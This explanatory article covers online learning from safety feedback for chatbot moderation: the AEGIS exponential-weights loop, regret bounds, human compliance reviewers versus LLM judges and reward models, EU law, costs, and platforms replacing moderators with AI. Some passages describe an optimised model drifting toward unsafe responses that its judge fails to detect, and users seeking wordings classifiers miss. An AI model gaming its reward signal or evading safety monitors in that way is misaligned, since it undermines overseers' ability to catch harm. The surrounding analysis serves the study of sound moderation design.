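# Automated judges in place of human reviewers as the source of safety feedback in online learning

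## What online learning with safety feedback is

Companies that run chatbots often place safety classifiers between the user and the language model to label each message or draft reply safe or unsafe. Suppose a bank runs three classifiers, and a customer asks the chatbot how people get around the daily transfer limit. Two classifiers label the question unsafe and one labels it safe. The chatbot has to act on one of these labels immediately. Later, a member of the bank's compliance team checks the case against the bank's rules and records the right label. If the system uses that record to decide which classifier to follow next time, it is learning online from safety feedback.

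In online learning, a model learns from a stream of cases and is updated after each case or small batch while it is in use. In batch learning, the usual alternative, engineers train a model on a fixed set of examples and then release it unchanged. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses spam filtering to show a weakness of batch learning. Spammers rewrite their messages to get past the filter, so new spam differs from the spam it was trained on. Safety classifiers have the same problem, because some users look for wordings that the classifier will miss and because companies revise their rules.

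An *expert* is any source of advice that a learning algorithm can follow. In safety moderation, the experts are classifiers, not human specialists. After the decision, the *feedback source* supplies the label that the algorithm treats as correct. Papers often call this source the oracle, which wrongly suggests that it is infallible. It may be a *compliance reviewer*, a person who labels cases for the organisation whose rules apply; an *LLM judge*, a general large language model prompted to give a label or a score; or a *scoring model*, usually a smaller model trained to return a number or a fixed label. The *safety policy* is the set of written rules, and a *custom policy* is one organisation's own version.

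*Loss* is the penalty for a decision, in the simplest case 0 if the decision matches the feedback and 1 if it does not. *Regret* is the system's total loss minus the total loss of the best single expert, which is known only afterwards. A regret of 20 after 1,000 cases means the bank had 20 more mistakes than if it had followed the best classifier from the start. Both quantities are measured against the feedback source's labels, so if those labels are wrong, the loss and regret are wrong too, and the calculation will not reveal the error.

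### The AEGIS loop

Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) applied this theory to moderating language models in *AEGIS*. The group, at the chip company NVIDIA, fine-tuned three classifiers on 11,000 human-labelled examples. Two started from Llama Guard, Meta's *guard classifier* (a scoring model that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe), and the third from a general model with 43 billion parameters. Annotators could label ambiguous cases "Needs Caution". One Llama Guard version learned to treat those cases as unsafe and the other as safe, so the ensemble has a built-in disagreement about borderline content.

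Which of those two is better depends on whose labels count. On the group's own test set the stricter version had an F1 score of 0.85 against 0.76 for the permissive one (F1 combines the share of unsafe items a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are right). On a set of moderation examples from OpenAI the order flipped, 0.68 against 0.77. A company that had to choose one of them before launch could easily choose wrong. AEGIS instead lets feedback settle the choice, through a loop in which every expert starts with a weight of 1:

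1. A message or reply arrives, and each expert labels it 0 for safe or 1 for unsafe.
2. The algorithm draws one expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and the system acts on that expert's label.
3. The feedback source supplies its own label.
4. The algorithm works out the loss of every expert and updates every weight:

new weight = old weight × exp(−η × loss)

The learning rate, η (eta), sets how much one mistake reduces an expert's weight. Ghosh and colleagues used 0.05. At that rate, an expert that errs keeps exp(−0.05), or about 95%, of its weight, and an expert that is right keeps all of it. A good expert is drawn more often only because the others lose weight.

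Here is the update for the bank's transfer-limit question, with equal weights at the start and a reviewer who records "unsafe":

| Expert | Label | Loss | Weight before | Weight after | Chance of a draw before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | unsafe | 0 | 1 | 1 | 33.3% | 33.9% |
| B | safe | 1 | 1 | 0.951 | 33.3% | 32.2% |
| C | unsafe | 0 | 1 | 1 | 33.3% | 33.9% |

One label barely changes the weights, but the effects of repeated mistakes compound. If B errs 20 times while A and C make no mistakes, B's weight falls to exp(−1), about 0.37, and its chance of being drawn falls to 15.5%. After 60 such mistakes, the chance is 2.4%.

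The update is the same whichever expert the algorithm drew in step 2, because a single correct label is enough to grade all of them. Srinivas, Woodruff and colleagues (2022) point this out in *Memory Bounds for the Experts Problem* for any problem with two possible answers. Other kinds of feedback give less information. For example, a doctor who gives a patient one treatment never learns how the alternatives would have gone. According to *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, this missing information adds an extra factor of √K to the regret bound, where K is the number of options.

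The random draw protects the system from an opponent who could predict its decisions if it always followed the heaviest expert. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), another textbook, gives a short proof using two experts, one that always blocks and one that always allows. On every round, the opponent predicts the algorithm's decision and sends a case for which it is wrong. The algorithm then errs every time, while the better expert errs at most half the time, so no predictable rule can guarantee fewer than twice the best expert's mistakes. A random draw removes the factor of two, which matters for a chatbot because some of its users are opponents.

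### What the regret bound promises

Ghosh and colleagues took the update rule from earlier theory, where it is called exponential weights, Hedge or multiplicative weights. The rule guarantees that after T rounds with K experts, the expected regret is at most of order √(T log K), whatever cases arrive. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* gives the bound with an explicit constant, √(2T ln K), for losses between 0 and 1.

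The proof tracks the sum of all the weights, which starts at K. In each round the sum falls to at most exp(−η × expected loss + η²/2) times its previous value. After T rounds it is therefore no larger than K × exp(−ηL + η²T/2), where L is the algorithm's expected total loss. The sum also cannot be smaller than the weight of the best expert alone, which is exp(−ηL*) if that expert's total loss is L*. Putting the two facts together and taking logarithms gives

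L − L* ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/2

The left side is the regret. On the right, the first term comes from not knowing at the start which expert is best, and the second comes from reacting to every label. A higher learning rate η shrinks the first term and increases the second. Setting η to √(2 ln K / T) balances them, and their sum is then √(2T ln K).

For the bank's three classifiers and 10,000 messages, that comes to about 148 extra mistakes, or 1.5 per hundred messages. Over a million messages it is about 1,480, or 0.15 per hundred. Adding experts raises the bound slowly. With 30 classifiers instead of three, the figure for 10,000 messages rises only to 261. The learning rate matters more. For three experts, a rate of 0.05 is best when the stream is about 880 cases long. At 10,000 cases, the bound for that fixed rate is 272, nearly double the 148 for the best rate. A rate that shrinks each round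 avoids this problem. *Online Learning with Many Experts* (2017) sets it to √(8 log K / t) in round t, which guarantees a regret of at most 4√(T log K) without knowing the stream's length in advance. Ghosh and colleagues mention the same formula as an option.

No algorithm could improve much on this. If coin flips decide every expert's loss, any algorithm has an expected loss of T/2, but the best of the K experts will, by luck, have a loss about √(½ T ln K) lower when T and K are large.

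The guarantee only compares the system with the best single expert in the ensemble over the whole run. That expert may be poor, and the guarantee is of little use if the ranking of experts changes halfway. At a fixed learning rate, the weights depend only on total mistakes. If classifier B has made 100 more mistakes than A, then A must make 100 more than B before their weights are equal again, even if B has been the better classifier for weeks. Ghosh and colleagues saw this delay in their own runs and tried adding a random perturbation to the weights, which let the algorithm switch sooner.

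### Adaptation rounds and compliance rounds

Running every classifier on every message is expensive, and no compliance team can label them all, so Ghosh and colleagues alternate two phases. In the adaptation phase, all the experts run and the feedback source labels each case for m rounds, until regret levels off. They take this as a sign that the algorithm has found the best expert. In the compliance phase, which lasts p rounds (p is much larger than m), the chosen expert decides alone while staff monitor its performance on a dashboard. The full ensemble then runs for another m rounds, the algorithm updates the weights again, and a different expert may take over. Engineers can also add new experts and retire weak ones along the way.

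This arrangement relies heavily on a few labels. Suppose the bank has reviewers label 500 messages and then lets the winning classifier handle the next 20,000. Each label then helps decide how 40 later messages are treated. But 500 labels don't separate similar classifiers well. If one classifier errs on 10% of cases and another on 12%, the gap after 500 cases is about ten mistakes. At a learning rate of 0.05, that gives the better classifier only 1.65 times the weight of the other. A feedback source slightly biased towards the worse one could reverse that order.

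*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), a more recent guardrail from Google Cloud AI Research and partner institutions, follows a similar cycle of use and updating but learns written rules instead of weights. It keeps one base classifier fixed and collects the mistakes that users report. Between periods of use, it turns those reports into short rules, such as a rule that people in confidential jobs may still share public information. When a similar case comes up, it adds the relevant rules to the classifier's prompt. Since user reports are few and sometimes wrong, a broad rule takes effect only once a cautious estimate of how often it is right is high enough. That estimate is a low quantile of a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution, where s counts the cases that support the rule and c those that contradict it. At the 5% quantile, a rule with no contradictions scores 0.22 with one supporting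 case and 0.87 with twenty. The plain AEGIS update has no such evidence requirement and counts the first label as much as the thousandth.

### Who supplies the feedback

AEGIS allows the feedback to come from the people who write the safety policy, a human in the loop, a scoring model or an LLM judge. Ghosh and colleagues consider the objection that a source able to supply the right label would make the classifiers unnecessary. They answer that in practice the source will probably be a safety compliance team, which gives feedback while it monitors the system. Human reviewers are few and slow, so the classifiers label most of the content and the reviewers' feedback guides them.

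An LLM judge or a scoring model can replace the human reviewers, but Ghosh and colleagues call this "less ideal" because of possible privacy issues, errors in machine learning models, and the failure of such models to adhere to custom safety policies. They give these reasons in a single sentence, without measurements. In their own trial of online learning, they used GPT-4 as the judge.

Fixing one of the three problems may not fix the others. A judge that is accurate on public benchmarks could still misapply the bank's rule about transfer limits, because that rule is specific to the bank. A judge that follows the rule perfectly could still be unusable if the bank isn't allowed to send customers' messages to an outside company. Running a small judge on the bank's own servers would keep the data in-house, but could produce more wrong labels.

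The NVIDIA group does use automated labels for some tasks. In *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) had people label whole conversations as safe or unsafe. For each unsafe conversation, a jury of three LLMs decided by majority vote whether the chatbot's reply was harmful or only the user's message was. Classifiers trained on the jury's labels were substantially better at judging replies than those trained on the conversation labels alone. But the jury answered a narrow question about a dataset that people had already checked, which is easier than guiding a live system.

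### When the feedback changes the model itself

The classifiers in the bank's system never change, but feedback can also be used in reinforcement learning, where it does change the model. A language model (the *trained model*) writes a response, a judge gives it a score (the *reward*), and an optimiser adjusts the numbers inside the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

*Model parameters* are the numbers inside a neural network that determine what it outputs. Engineers also call them weights, so they can be confused with the *expert weights* in AEGIS, each of which sets how often an ensemble follows one classifier.

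Automated judges often provide the safety feedback. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) trains a safety classifier that also explains its labels. Ordinary training on examples had made the classifier over-cautious, so the researchers added reinforcement learning with an all-or-nothing reward from an LLM judge. The judge checks that the label matches the known answer and that the explanation is consistent with both. *IntentionReasoner* (2025) trains a model to rewrite risky queries into safe ones. The researchers use a guard classifier, WildGuard, to score candidate rewrites when selecting training examples, and the reward combines fixed rules with scores from purpose-built reward models. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses a small reward model to score responses during training. Every few hundred steps, a model stronger than the one being trained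 grades fresh responses, and the researchers retrain the reward model on those grades.

"Online" in such papers often means only that the responses come from the current version of the model, in a laboratory, before any customer sees it. Some researchers want the model's parameters to keep changing after deployment. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) extracts lessons from the text of a deployed model's interactions and trains them into its parameters. It avoids reward models, on the grounds that building one for every new deployment is impractical. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026), an agent gets one piece of user feedback per task, then makes further attempts internally and scores them itself, so most of its feedback is automated.

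The two ways of using feedback differ greatly in how many numbers they learn. AEGIS learns one per expert, so three for the bank. A language model has billions of parameters, and even methods that train only a small add-on usually adjust millions. *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges* (Ghari, Peters and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Apple that combines both kinds of learning to predict the ratings people would give a response. Reinforcement learning first trains a small language model to write explanations, using rewards from a scoring model. In use, the system decides how much to rely on its own small models and how much to bring in a larger one. From occasional human labels, that part learns just four numbers, two of them by the same exponential update as in AEGIS.

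The number of labels needed affects who can realistically give the feedback. A few hundred are enough to distinguish three clearly different classifiers, and a compliance team can produce that many. *IntentionReasoner* used 24,000 examples for reinforcement learning, and its method compares several responses to each prompt, so a single pass requires far more than 24,000 scores. The twelve annotators on the AEGIS project took about three months to produce 86,736 labels. Reinforcement learning at this scale more or less requires an automated judge.

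The other difference, probably the more important one for safety, is that an expert in the AEGIS loop cannot adapt its output to the feedback source, while a trained model can. The expert returns the same label regardless of feedback, and the update only changes how often the system acts on that label. At worst, bad feedback puts all the weight on the worst classifier in the ensemble, which engineers can test in advance. (Ghosh and colleagues suggest that experts might also learn from feedback placed in their prompts, which would loosen this limit.) By contrast, training moves a model's responses towards whatever the judge scores highly. If the judge fails to detect some kinds of unsafe response, the optimiser can push the model towards them and produce responses that nobody has seen or tested.

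## Why human compliance reviewers are preferred

Ghosh and colleagues object to automated feedback only because of what a judge might get wrong or leak. But a bank could have reasons, some stronger than others, to prefer human reviewers even if its automated judge were very accurate. Its compliance reviewers help decide what the policy means, know the business, can be held accountable for their decisions, and probably make different mistakes from the classifiers.

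### Authority and context

Suppose the bank's rules forbid helping customers evade transfer limits. A customer who asks how people get around the daily limit may be planning a fraud or may need to pay a house deposit by Friday, and the written rule doesn't make clear which answer is acceptable. If the head of compliance decides that the chatbot may explain how to request a temporary increase, that decision becomes part of the policy. An LLM judge labeling the same question can only predict what the bank would decide.

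The AEGIS annotators extended their policy in a similar way. When a text was toxic but fitted no listed category, they chose "Other" and wrote in their own category. Only 132 examples were labelled "Other", but Ghosh and colleagues drew at least nine further risk categories from them, including fraud, malware and unauthorised advice. An automated judge could also suggest new categories, but someone at the company would still have to decide whether to adopt them.

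This authority matters only on unclear cases. In the AEGIS data, about 13% of examples are labeled "Needs Caution", so it might affect about one case in eight. On the rest, a good label mostly depends on reading the rules correctly. The authority also comes from the reviewer's job rather than from being human, so a contract moderator who applies the bank's rulebook from another country has no more right to reinterpret it than a language model does. The bank could declare its automated judge's labels final, but nobody at the bank would then have chosen its policy on borderline cases.

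Reviewers' knowledge of context is a weaker reason to prefer them, because much of it can go into an automated judge's prompt. A reviewer may know that the bank launched a new account on Monday, or that a colleague allowed the same wording last week. Someone could write both facts down for the judge, much as LiSA turns user reports into short rules, and the reviewer would then lose that advantage.

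Human reviewers may also understand ordinary situations better than automated judges do. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi et al., 2025) compared how professional reviewers and six language models labelled 1,500 social media videos for Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable content. All six models put a Japanese video about caffeine addiction under drugs, alcohol and tobacco, and two did the same with a video about a lawn-care company titled "grass dealer". The reviewers labelled both correctly. But a reviewer passed a video about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, which all six models correctly put under death and injury. The models' mistakes were failures of general knowledge, which are probably less common in newer models, and they are weak evidence about knowledge of one company's business.

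### Accountability and independence

A manager, a regulator or an angry customer can ask a human reviewer to justify a decision, and the reviewer can object before the harm is done. An LLM judge can give reasons for a label, but it can't lose its job or be summoned to a hearing. The public radio station WYSU (2025) carried a report on Meta's plan to automate its internal reviews of product changes, which are closer to compliance work than moderating posts is. In the report, a former Meta executive warned that launching more products faster, with less scrutiny and opposition, creates higher risks.

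Recording who made each label does little for accountability, though, if that person had no time to think. Someone who labels a case a minute for eight hours makes 480 decisions and will barely remember the reasons for the 300th. The AEGIS project held its annotators accountable through audits. Project leads rechecked at least 15% of the work and sent each annotator corrections with a short explanation that referred to the guidelines. A company could audit an LLM judge in the same way and make a manager answerable for its labels. Accountability is therefore a better argument for having a responsible person than for having that person label every case.

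A reviewer catches more of a classifier's mistakes when the two err independently. Suppose a classifier mislabels 100 of 1,000 messages. A human reviewer who errs on 10% of messages, independently of the classifier, would repeat about ten of those mistakes and catch the other 90. An automated judge with the same error rate that errs on exactly the same messages as the classifier would catch none of them, so the classifier would appear to have made no mistakes.

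Real judges probably fall between these extremes, since developers train language models on overlapping text. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta all misjudged the caffeine video. Levi and colleagues chose this one example to illustrate failures, so it doesn't show how often models from different companies misjudge the same case.

Human reviewers can also lose their independence. Reviewers who see the classifier's label before they decide may simply accept it. The AEGIS project used software that hid each annotator's labels from the others to guard against a similar influence between colleagues. Reviewers and classifiers can also share mistakes through the training data. If the same team labels the classifiers' training examples and later supplies the live feedback, the classifiers will have learned some of the team's blind spots. Automated judges can learn these blind spots too. Meta trained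 its moderation models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which summarises a report in the Financial Times.

### What the law requires

Several EU laws require people to be involved in certain decisions. Under Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act, online platforms must have qualified staff supervise decisions on moderation complaints, such as a user's appeal against the removal of a post. Platforms may not make these decisions solely by automated means. The rule has applied generally since February 2024, with an exemption for small companies. It wouldn't normally apply to a bank's customer-service chatbot, because the chatbot doesn't publish users' posts.

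Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Article 22 would probably apply if the bank's system froze a customer's account because a classifier had flagged some messages. Blocking one chatbot reply would usually be too minor for it to apply.

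Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to override them and staying aware of the tendency to trust them too much. This requirement takes effect in December 2027 at the earliest. High-risk uses under the Act include credit scoring and recruitment, but a chatbot's safety filter is not high-risk merely because it blocks messages.

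None of these articles plainly governs the labels a company uses to update expert weights or train a model, since such labels usually arrive after the decision and affect only later cases. But the laws can still affect the supply of labels, because a platform that must have staff handle complaints can learn from their decisions. Those decisions are a skewed sample, because a bank customer whose innocent question was blocked might complain, while one who received working instructions for a fraud would not.

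### How good human labels are

The AEGIS annotation effort illustrates what careful labelling involves. Eight of the twelve annotators had a background in creative writing and four in engineering, and two more people checked quality. At least three annotators labelled each of the 26,541 examples. The annotators had group training about every two weeks, an FAQ that the leads kept up to date, and at least one full working day between batches to correct their own labels. Even so, they agreed only about 74% of the time.

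A rough calculation shows what that could mean for the accuracy of a single label. Suppose 74% is the chance that two annotators agree, each case has just two possible labels, and annotators err independently with the same probability. If each is right with probability p, then

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.74

which gives p ≈ 0.85. One annotator would be wrong on roughly one case in seven, while a majority of three would be right about 94% of the time. The real picture is messier. The annotators chose among more than a dozen categories, so some of their disagreements were about the kind of harm and not about whether there was any. On ambiguous cases their errors may also coincide, which makes a majority vote less useful. Still, a bank that takes its feedback from one reviewer per case should expect a fair number of wrong labels.

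People with a shared understanding of the rules can do better. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two of the researchers independently labelled posts from the social network Bluesky under its own moderation categories, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.813, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If half the posts had been unsafe, that would correspond to agreeing on about 91% of them. The researchers agreed less with Bluesky itself, which moderates with a mix of people and software. They judged 83.7% of the posts it had moderated to be unsafe and saw no violation in the rest, about one in six.

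*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that human judgments are often a poor standard for evaluating LLM judges. It cites a review of twenty years of research on computer-generated text, which found that researchers often gave annotators vague instructions and undefined criteria, so annotators understood the task differently from the researchers. Most of this research concerned qualities such as fluency, and a safety policy with worked examples should produce more consistent labels. But the argument still applies to any company that tests a judge by its agreement with reviewers, because the score is hard to interpret if the reviewers disagree among themselves.

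Levi and colleagues give the most direct comparison of human reviewers and models, and they include costs. Both reviewed at most the first 60 seconds of each video. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the video featured alcohol, and a "yes" to any question put the video in the risky group.

| Labeller | Risky videos caught | Alarms that were right | F1 | Cost for 1,500 videos |
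|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 97% | 98% | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98% | 84% | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 95% | 87% | 0.91 | $28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 96% | 86% | 0.90 | $28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85% | 92% | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 94% | 0.87 | $419 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 86% | 87% | 0.86 | $459 |

These rates imply about 40 mistakes by the reviewers and about 155 by Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The reviewers cost $946 more, or roughly $8 for each mistake avoided. That may be too much to keep an advertisement off the wrong video, but it is very little to prevent dangerous advice to a suicidal customer.

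The comparison probably favours the reviewers. The correct labels came from their own work, and their score comes from a senior colleague's check of a sample. All six models are also well behind today's best. The reviewers worked for Zefr, not for the advertisers, so the results can't show whether an organisation's own policy staff would label better than contractors.

### Volume, delay and distress

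The usual argument against human review is that there is too much to read. Reviewing a million items a day at one minute each takes about 16,700 hours, or 2,100 people working eight-hour shifts. Giving them two days off a week raises the number to 2,900, and collecting three labels per item would triple it. At the cost per video that Levi and colleagues measured, labeling a million items once would cost about $650,000 a day with human reviewers, compared with $19,000 with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

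One minute per label may also be too low an estimate. If the AEGIS annotators worked full time for three months, each produced about 115 labels per working day, or one every four minutes, including time for training and corrections.

However, a system like AEGIS doesn't need a label for every item. Labeling the bank's 500 feedback cases three times each would take 25 hours at a minute per label, or about 105 hours at the AEGIS pace. A small team could do that in a week, so volume is a weak objection to using human reviewers for this kind of feedback.

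Delay is a bigger problem for online learning. If the bank receives 10,000 messages a day and its reviewers label a sample the next morning, the system makes 10,000 decisions before it learns anything from them. Someone who finds a wording that the favoured classifier misses can use it all day. An LLM judge could return a label within seconds.

The work can also harm the people who do it. Levi and colleagues cite research documenting the effects of disturbing content on moderators' well-being. The Association for Progressive Communications, a campaign group, writes in *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* that moderation has long relied on underpaid workers and "outsourced trauma". For the AEGIS project, NVIDIA took only volunteers, told them about the material in advance and had the project leads meet each of them regularly to check they were still comfortable with it.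 This care is easier to provide for twelve people over three months, as in AEGIS, than for thousands over years.

Long shifts of this kind of reading are also likely to make reviewers less careful, and some will leave. When they do, the company loses some of the unwritten knowledge that made them valuable, and replacements need training before they can apply the policy consistently. Each additional reviewer is also one more person who reads customers' private messages.

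### Platforms that have replaced reviewers

Large platforms are already moving this work to AI. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely less on outside companies for moderation over the next few years, as its newer AI systems proved better than its existing methods. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture among the companies that have supplied Meta's moderators. Meta reports that the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, made over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught.

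*Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report, says that language models have replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review, and that the company plans to raise the share to around 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. In Meta's tests, the models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations. One insider said that the models still remove or hide harmless posts and that there is too little oversight for such a fast change. The move should save Meta billions of dollars a year, though the company denies that cost is the reason.

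Meta's figures conflict with those of Levi and colleagues. Newer models probably explain part of the difference. It may also matter that Meta compared its models with moderators working at high volume, while Zefr's reviewers were building a research dataset under a senior colleague's supervision. Human accuracy depends a great deal on who the reviewers are and how much time they have, and a compliance team that labels a few hundred cases a week may be more like Zefr's reviewers than Meta's contractors.

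TikTok has been cutting moderation staff as well. The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026) reports layoffs in Singapore in July and, citing other media, in Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe. *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the company announced in August that it would close the office and cut 250 jobs, including moderation jobs. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) describes a shift to "AI-first moderation" that dismissed workers are contesting. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) attributes TikTok and Meta's layoffs in Ireland and Spain, which affect hundreds of workers, to the transfer of work elsewhere as well as to automation.

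These companies have mainly replaced people who made routine decisions, which the AEGIS design assigns to classifiers anyway. Meta says its staff will continue to train and evaluate the AI systems and will play a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. That resembles the role Ghosh and colleagues give to a compliance team. But if people review few ordinary posts, they will produce few new labels for them, and Meta's models learned partly from such labels.

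## How LLM judges and scoring models produce the feedback

Where people label only a few cases, software has to supply the rest of the feedback. To compare the kinds of automated judge, take the customer's question about how people get around the daily transfer limit, and suppose the bank has this two-line policy:

> Violation (1): the customer wants to move more than the limit without the bank's approval, for example by splitting a payment across accounts.
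>
> No violation (0): the customer wants to know what the limit is, why it exists or how to get it raised.

Neither line clearly covers the question.

### LLM judges

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "LLM-as-a-judge" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, where they used GPT-4 to grade chatbots' answers. Their judge compared two answers, scored a single answer, or graded an answer using a reference solution. On general questions, GPT-4 agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. An ensemble usually needs only a label for a single item as feedback. Comparisons are more useful in reinforcement learning, where a model writes several responses to the same prompt.

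A safety judge needs the policy as well as the item. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models built for this, both of which anyone can download. They take a policy and an item, reason about how the policy applies, and return a classification. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a prompt with four parts:

1. Instructions, including the exact form of the answer.
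2. Definitions. The bank would have to define "the bank's approval".
3. Criteria for violations and for safe content, like the two lines above.
4. Four to six short examples close to the boundary, each labelled 0 or 1.

The guide advises against words such as "usually" and suggests sending ambiguous cases to manual review. Policies of 400 to 600 tokens (roughly 300 to 450 words) did best in early tests, though the models can give reasonable results with policies of about 10,000 tokens. The model can answer with just a 0 or 1, or it can add the number of the rule and a short rationale. Companies don't have to write every policy themselves. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI released a set of policies already written as prompts for these models (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026).

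A judge can make far fewer errors when it reasons before giving a verdict. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare two weaker chatbots' answers to ten maths questions, and ran each comparison with the answers in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. This fell to 6 when it reasoned first, and to 3 when the prompt included a reference solution. Safety questions rarely have a reference solution. The closest equivalent is probably a compliance reviewer's decision on a similar case, which the bank could add to the prompt as an example.

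Reasoning at length can make a judge more accurate, but it takes much longer. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) ran a small four-billion-parameter model on a laptop's graphics chip. When the model reasoned at length, it picked the right answer in 84% of difficult pairs but took a median of 117 seconds per judgment. A model of the same size that gave its verdict without reasoning first took 0.7 seconds and got 67% to 68% right.

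### From a verdict to a loss

The simplest way to use the judge's output, a 0 or 1, is to treat it as the correct label. Ghosh and colleagues did this with GPT-4's verdicts, although the prompts in their trial came from an OpenAI moderation dataset that has its own labels.

A label alone doesn't show how close the decision was. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so software can read the probabilities of "1" and "0" at the point where the verdict belongs. Suppose these are 0.66 and 0.28 for the transfer question, with the remaining 0.06 spread over other tokens. Dividing 0.66 by the sum of the two, 0.94, gives a 70% probability of a violation. This calculation works best when the judge answers immediately. After a long chain of reasoning, the verdict token tends to get a probability near 0 or 1 because the reasoning has already settled the answer. Developers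 can instead ask the judge to state its confidence as a number, or call it several times and count the verdicts.

If the judge gives a probability instead of a firm label, each expert's loss is the probability that the expert was wrong. In the earlier example, classifiers A and C labelled the transfer question unsafe and B labelled it safe. If the judge puts the probability of a violation at 0.7, A and C each get a loss of 0.3 and B gets 0.7. At a learning rate of 0.05, B loses about 2% of its weight relative to the others, compared with 5% after a firm "unsafe". In general, the relative change is about 2p − 1 times as large as for a firm label, where p is the probability of the more likely answer. A judge that is unsure, at p = 0.5, therefore leaves the relative weights unchanged, which seems right because its answer gives no information about the case.

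Repeated calls to the same model on the same item are far from independent, which limits how much a majority vote can help. If five calls were independent and each had an 85% chance of being right, the majority would be right 97% of the time. But when Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, sent 96 repeated requests to a judge called Jev, they never got a different decision, so voting would have corrected none of its errors. Changing something between calls is more informative. Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. Judges from different companies also share many mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) examined Jev's most confident errors and found that 96% of the verdicts from three other companies' models repeated the same wrong answer. If the errors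 were independent, about half would have matched.

Sometimes the judge returns a broken record or no verdict at all. Wang and Gao (2026), in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security*, had five judges look for unsafe behaviour in logs of AI agents' actions. One of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, returned a valid verdict on only 59% of the 5,219 logs. On one set of 500 logs, it failed more often on the unsafe ones, giving valid verdicts for only 6% of them, compared with 54% of the safe ones. A system that skipped logs without valid verdicts would learn almost entirely from safe cases and would hardly ever penalise an expert for missing harm.

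### Reward models

A reward model is usually a language model modified to output one number instead of text. Its developers show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. For the transfer question, reply A might explain how to request a temporary increase, and reply B might suggest splitting the payment across accounts. The standard method assumes that the probability of a person preferring A depends only on the difference between the two scores:

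P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the pairwise loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −ln σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

Suppose the model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The difference of 0.8 implies a 69% chance that a person prefers A. If the person chose A, the loss is 0.37, and training widens the gap a little. If the person chose B, the loss is 1.17, and training pushes more strongly to narrow the gap or reverse it.

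The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. A score of 1.2 therefore doesn't mean that a reply is safe. To turn scores into labels, the bank would need to choose a cut-off using cases its reviewers had already labelled. The lack of an absolute scale matters less in reinforcement learning, which mostly uses scores to tell which responses are better than others.

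A reward model also has no built-in way to take in a policy. Its standards come from the people who made the comparisons, and if they didn't know about the bank's rule on temporary increases, the scores won't reflect it. The bank can change those standards only by collecting new comparisons and retraining the model.

### Guard classifiers and small scorers

Developers train a guard classifier on single items with known labels. The loss for each item is −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label, so the loss falls from 0.51 when p is 60% to 0.05 when p is 95%. When the classifier is itself a language model, it learns to write the label as a word, sometimes followed by a category. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, the same loss also covers every word of the classifier's explanation.

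Training a guard classifier takes modest resources. Ghosh and colleagues trained their two Llama Guard versions on one machine with eight graphics processors, going through the training examples three times. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained a small add-on. Most of the resources go into labeling the examples. OpenAI describes curating thousands of examples for each traditional classifier, which then has to infer the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common. If the training examples don't distinguish evading a limit from raising one, the classifier will label the transfer question according to whichever examples its wording resembles.

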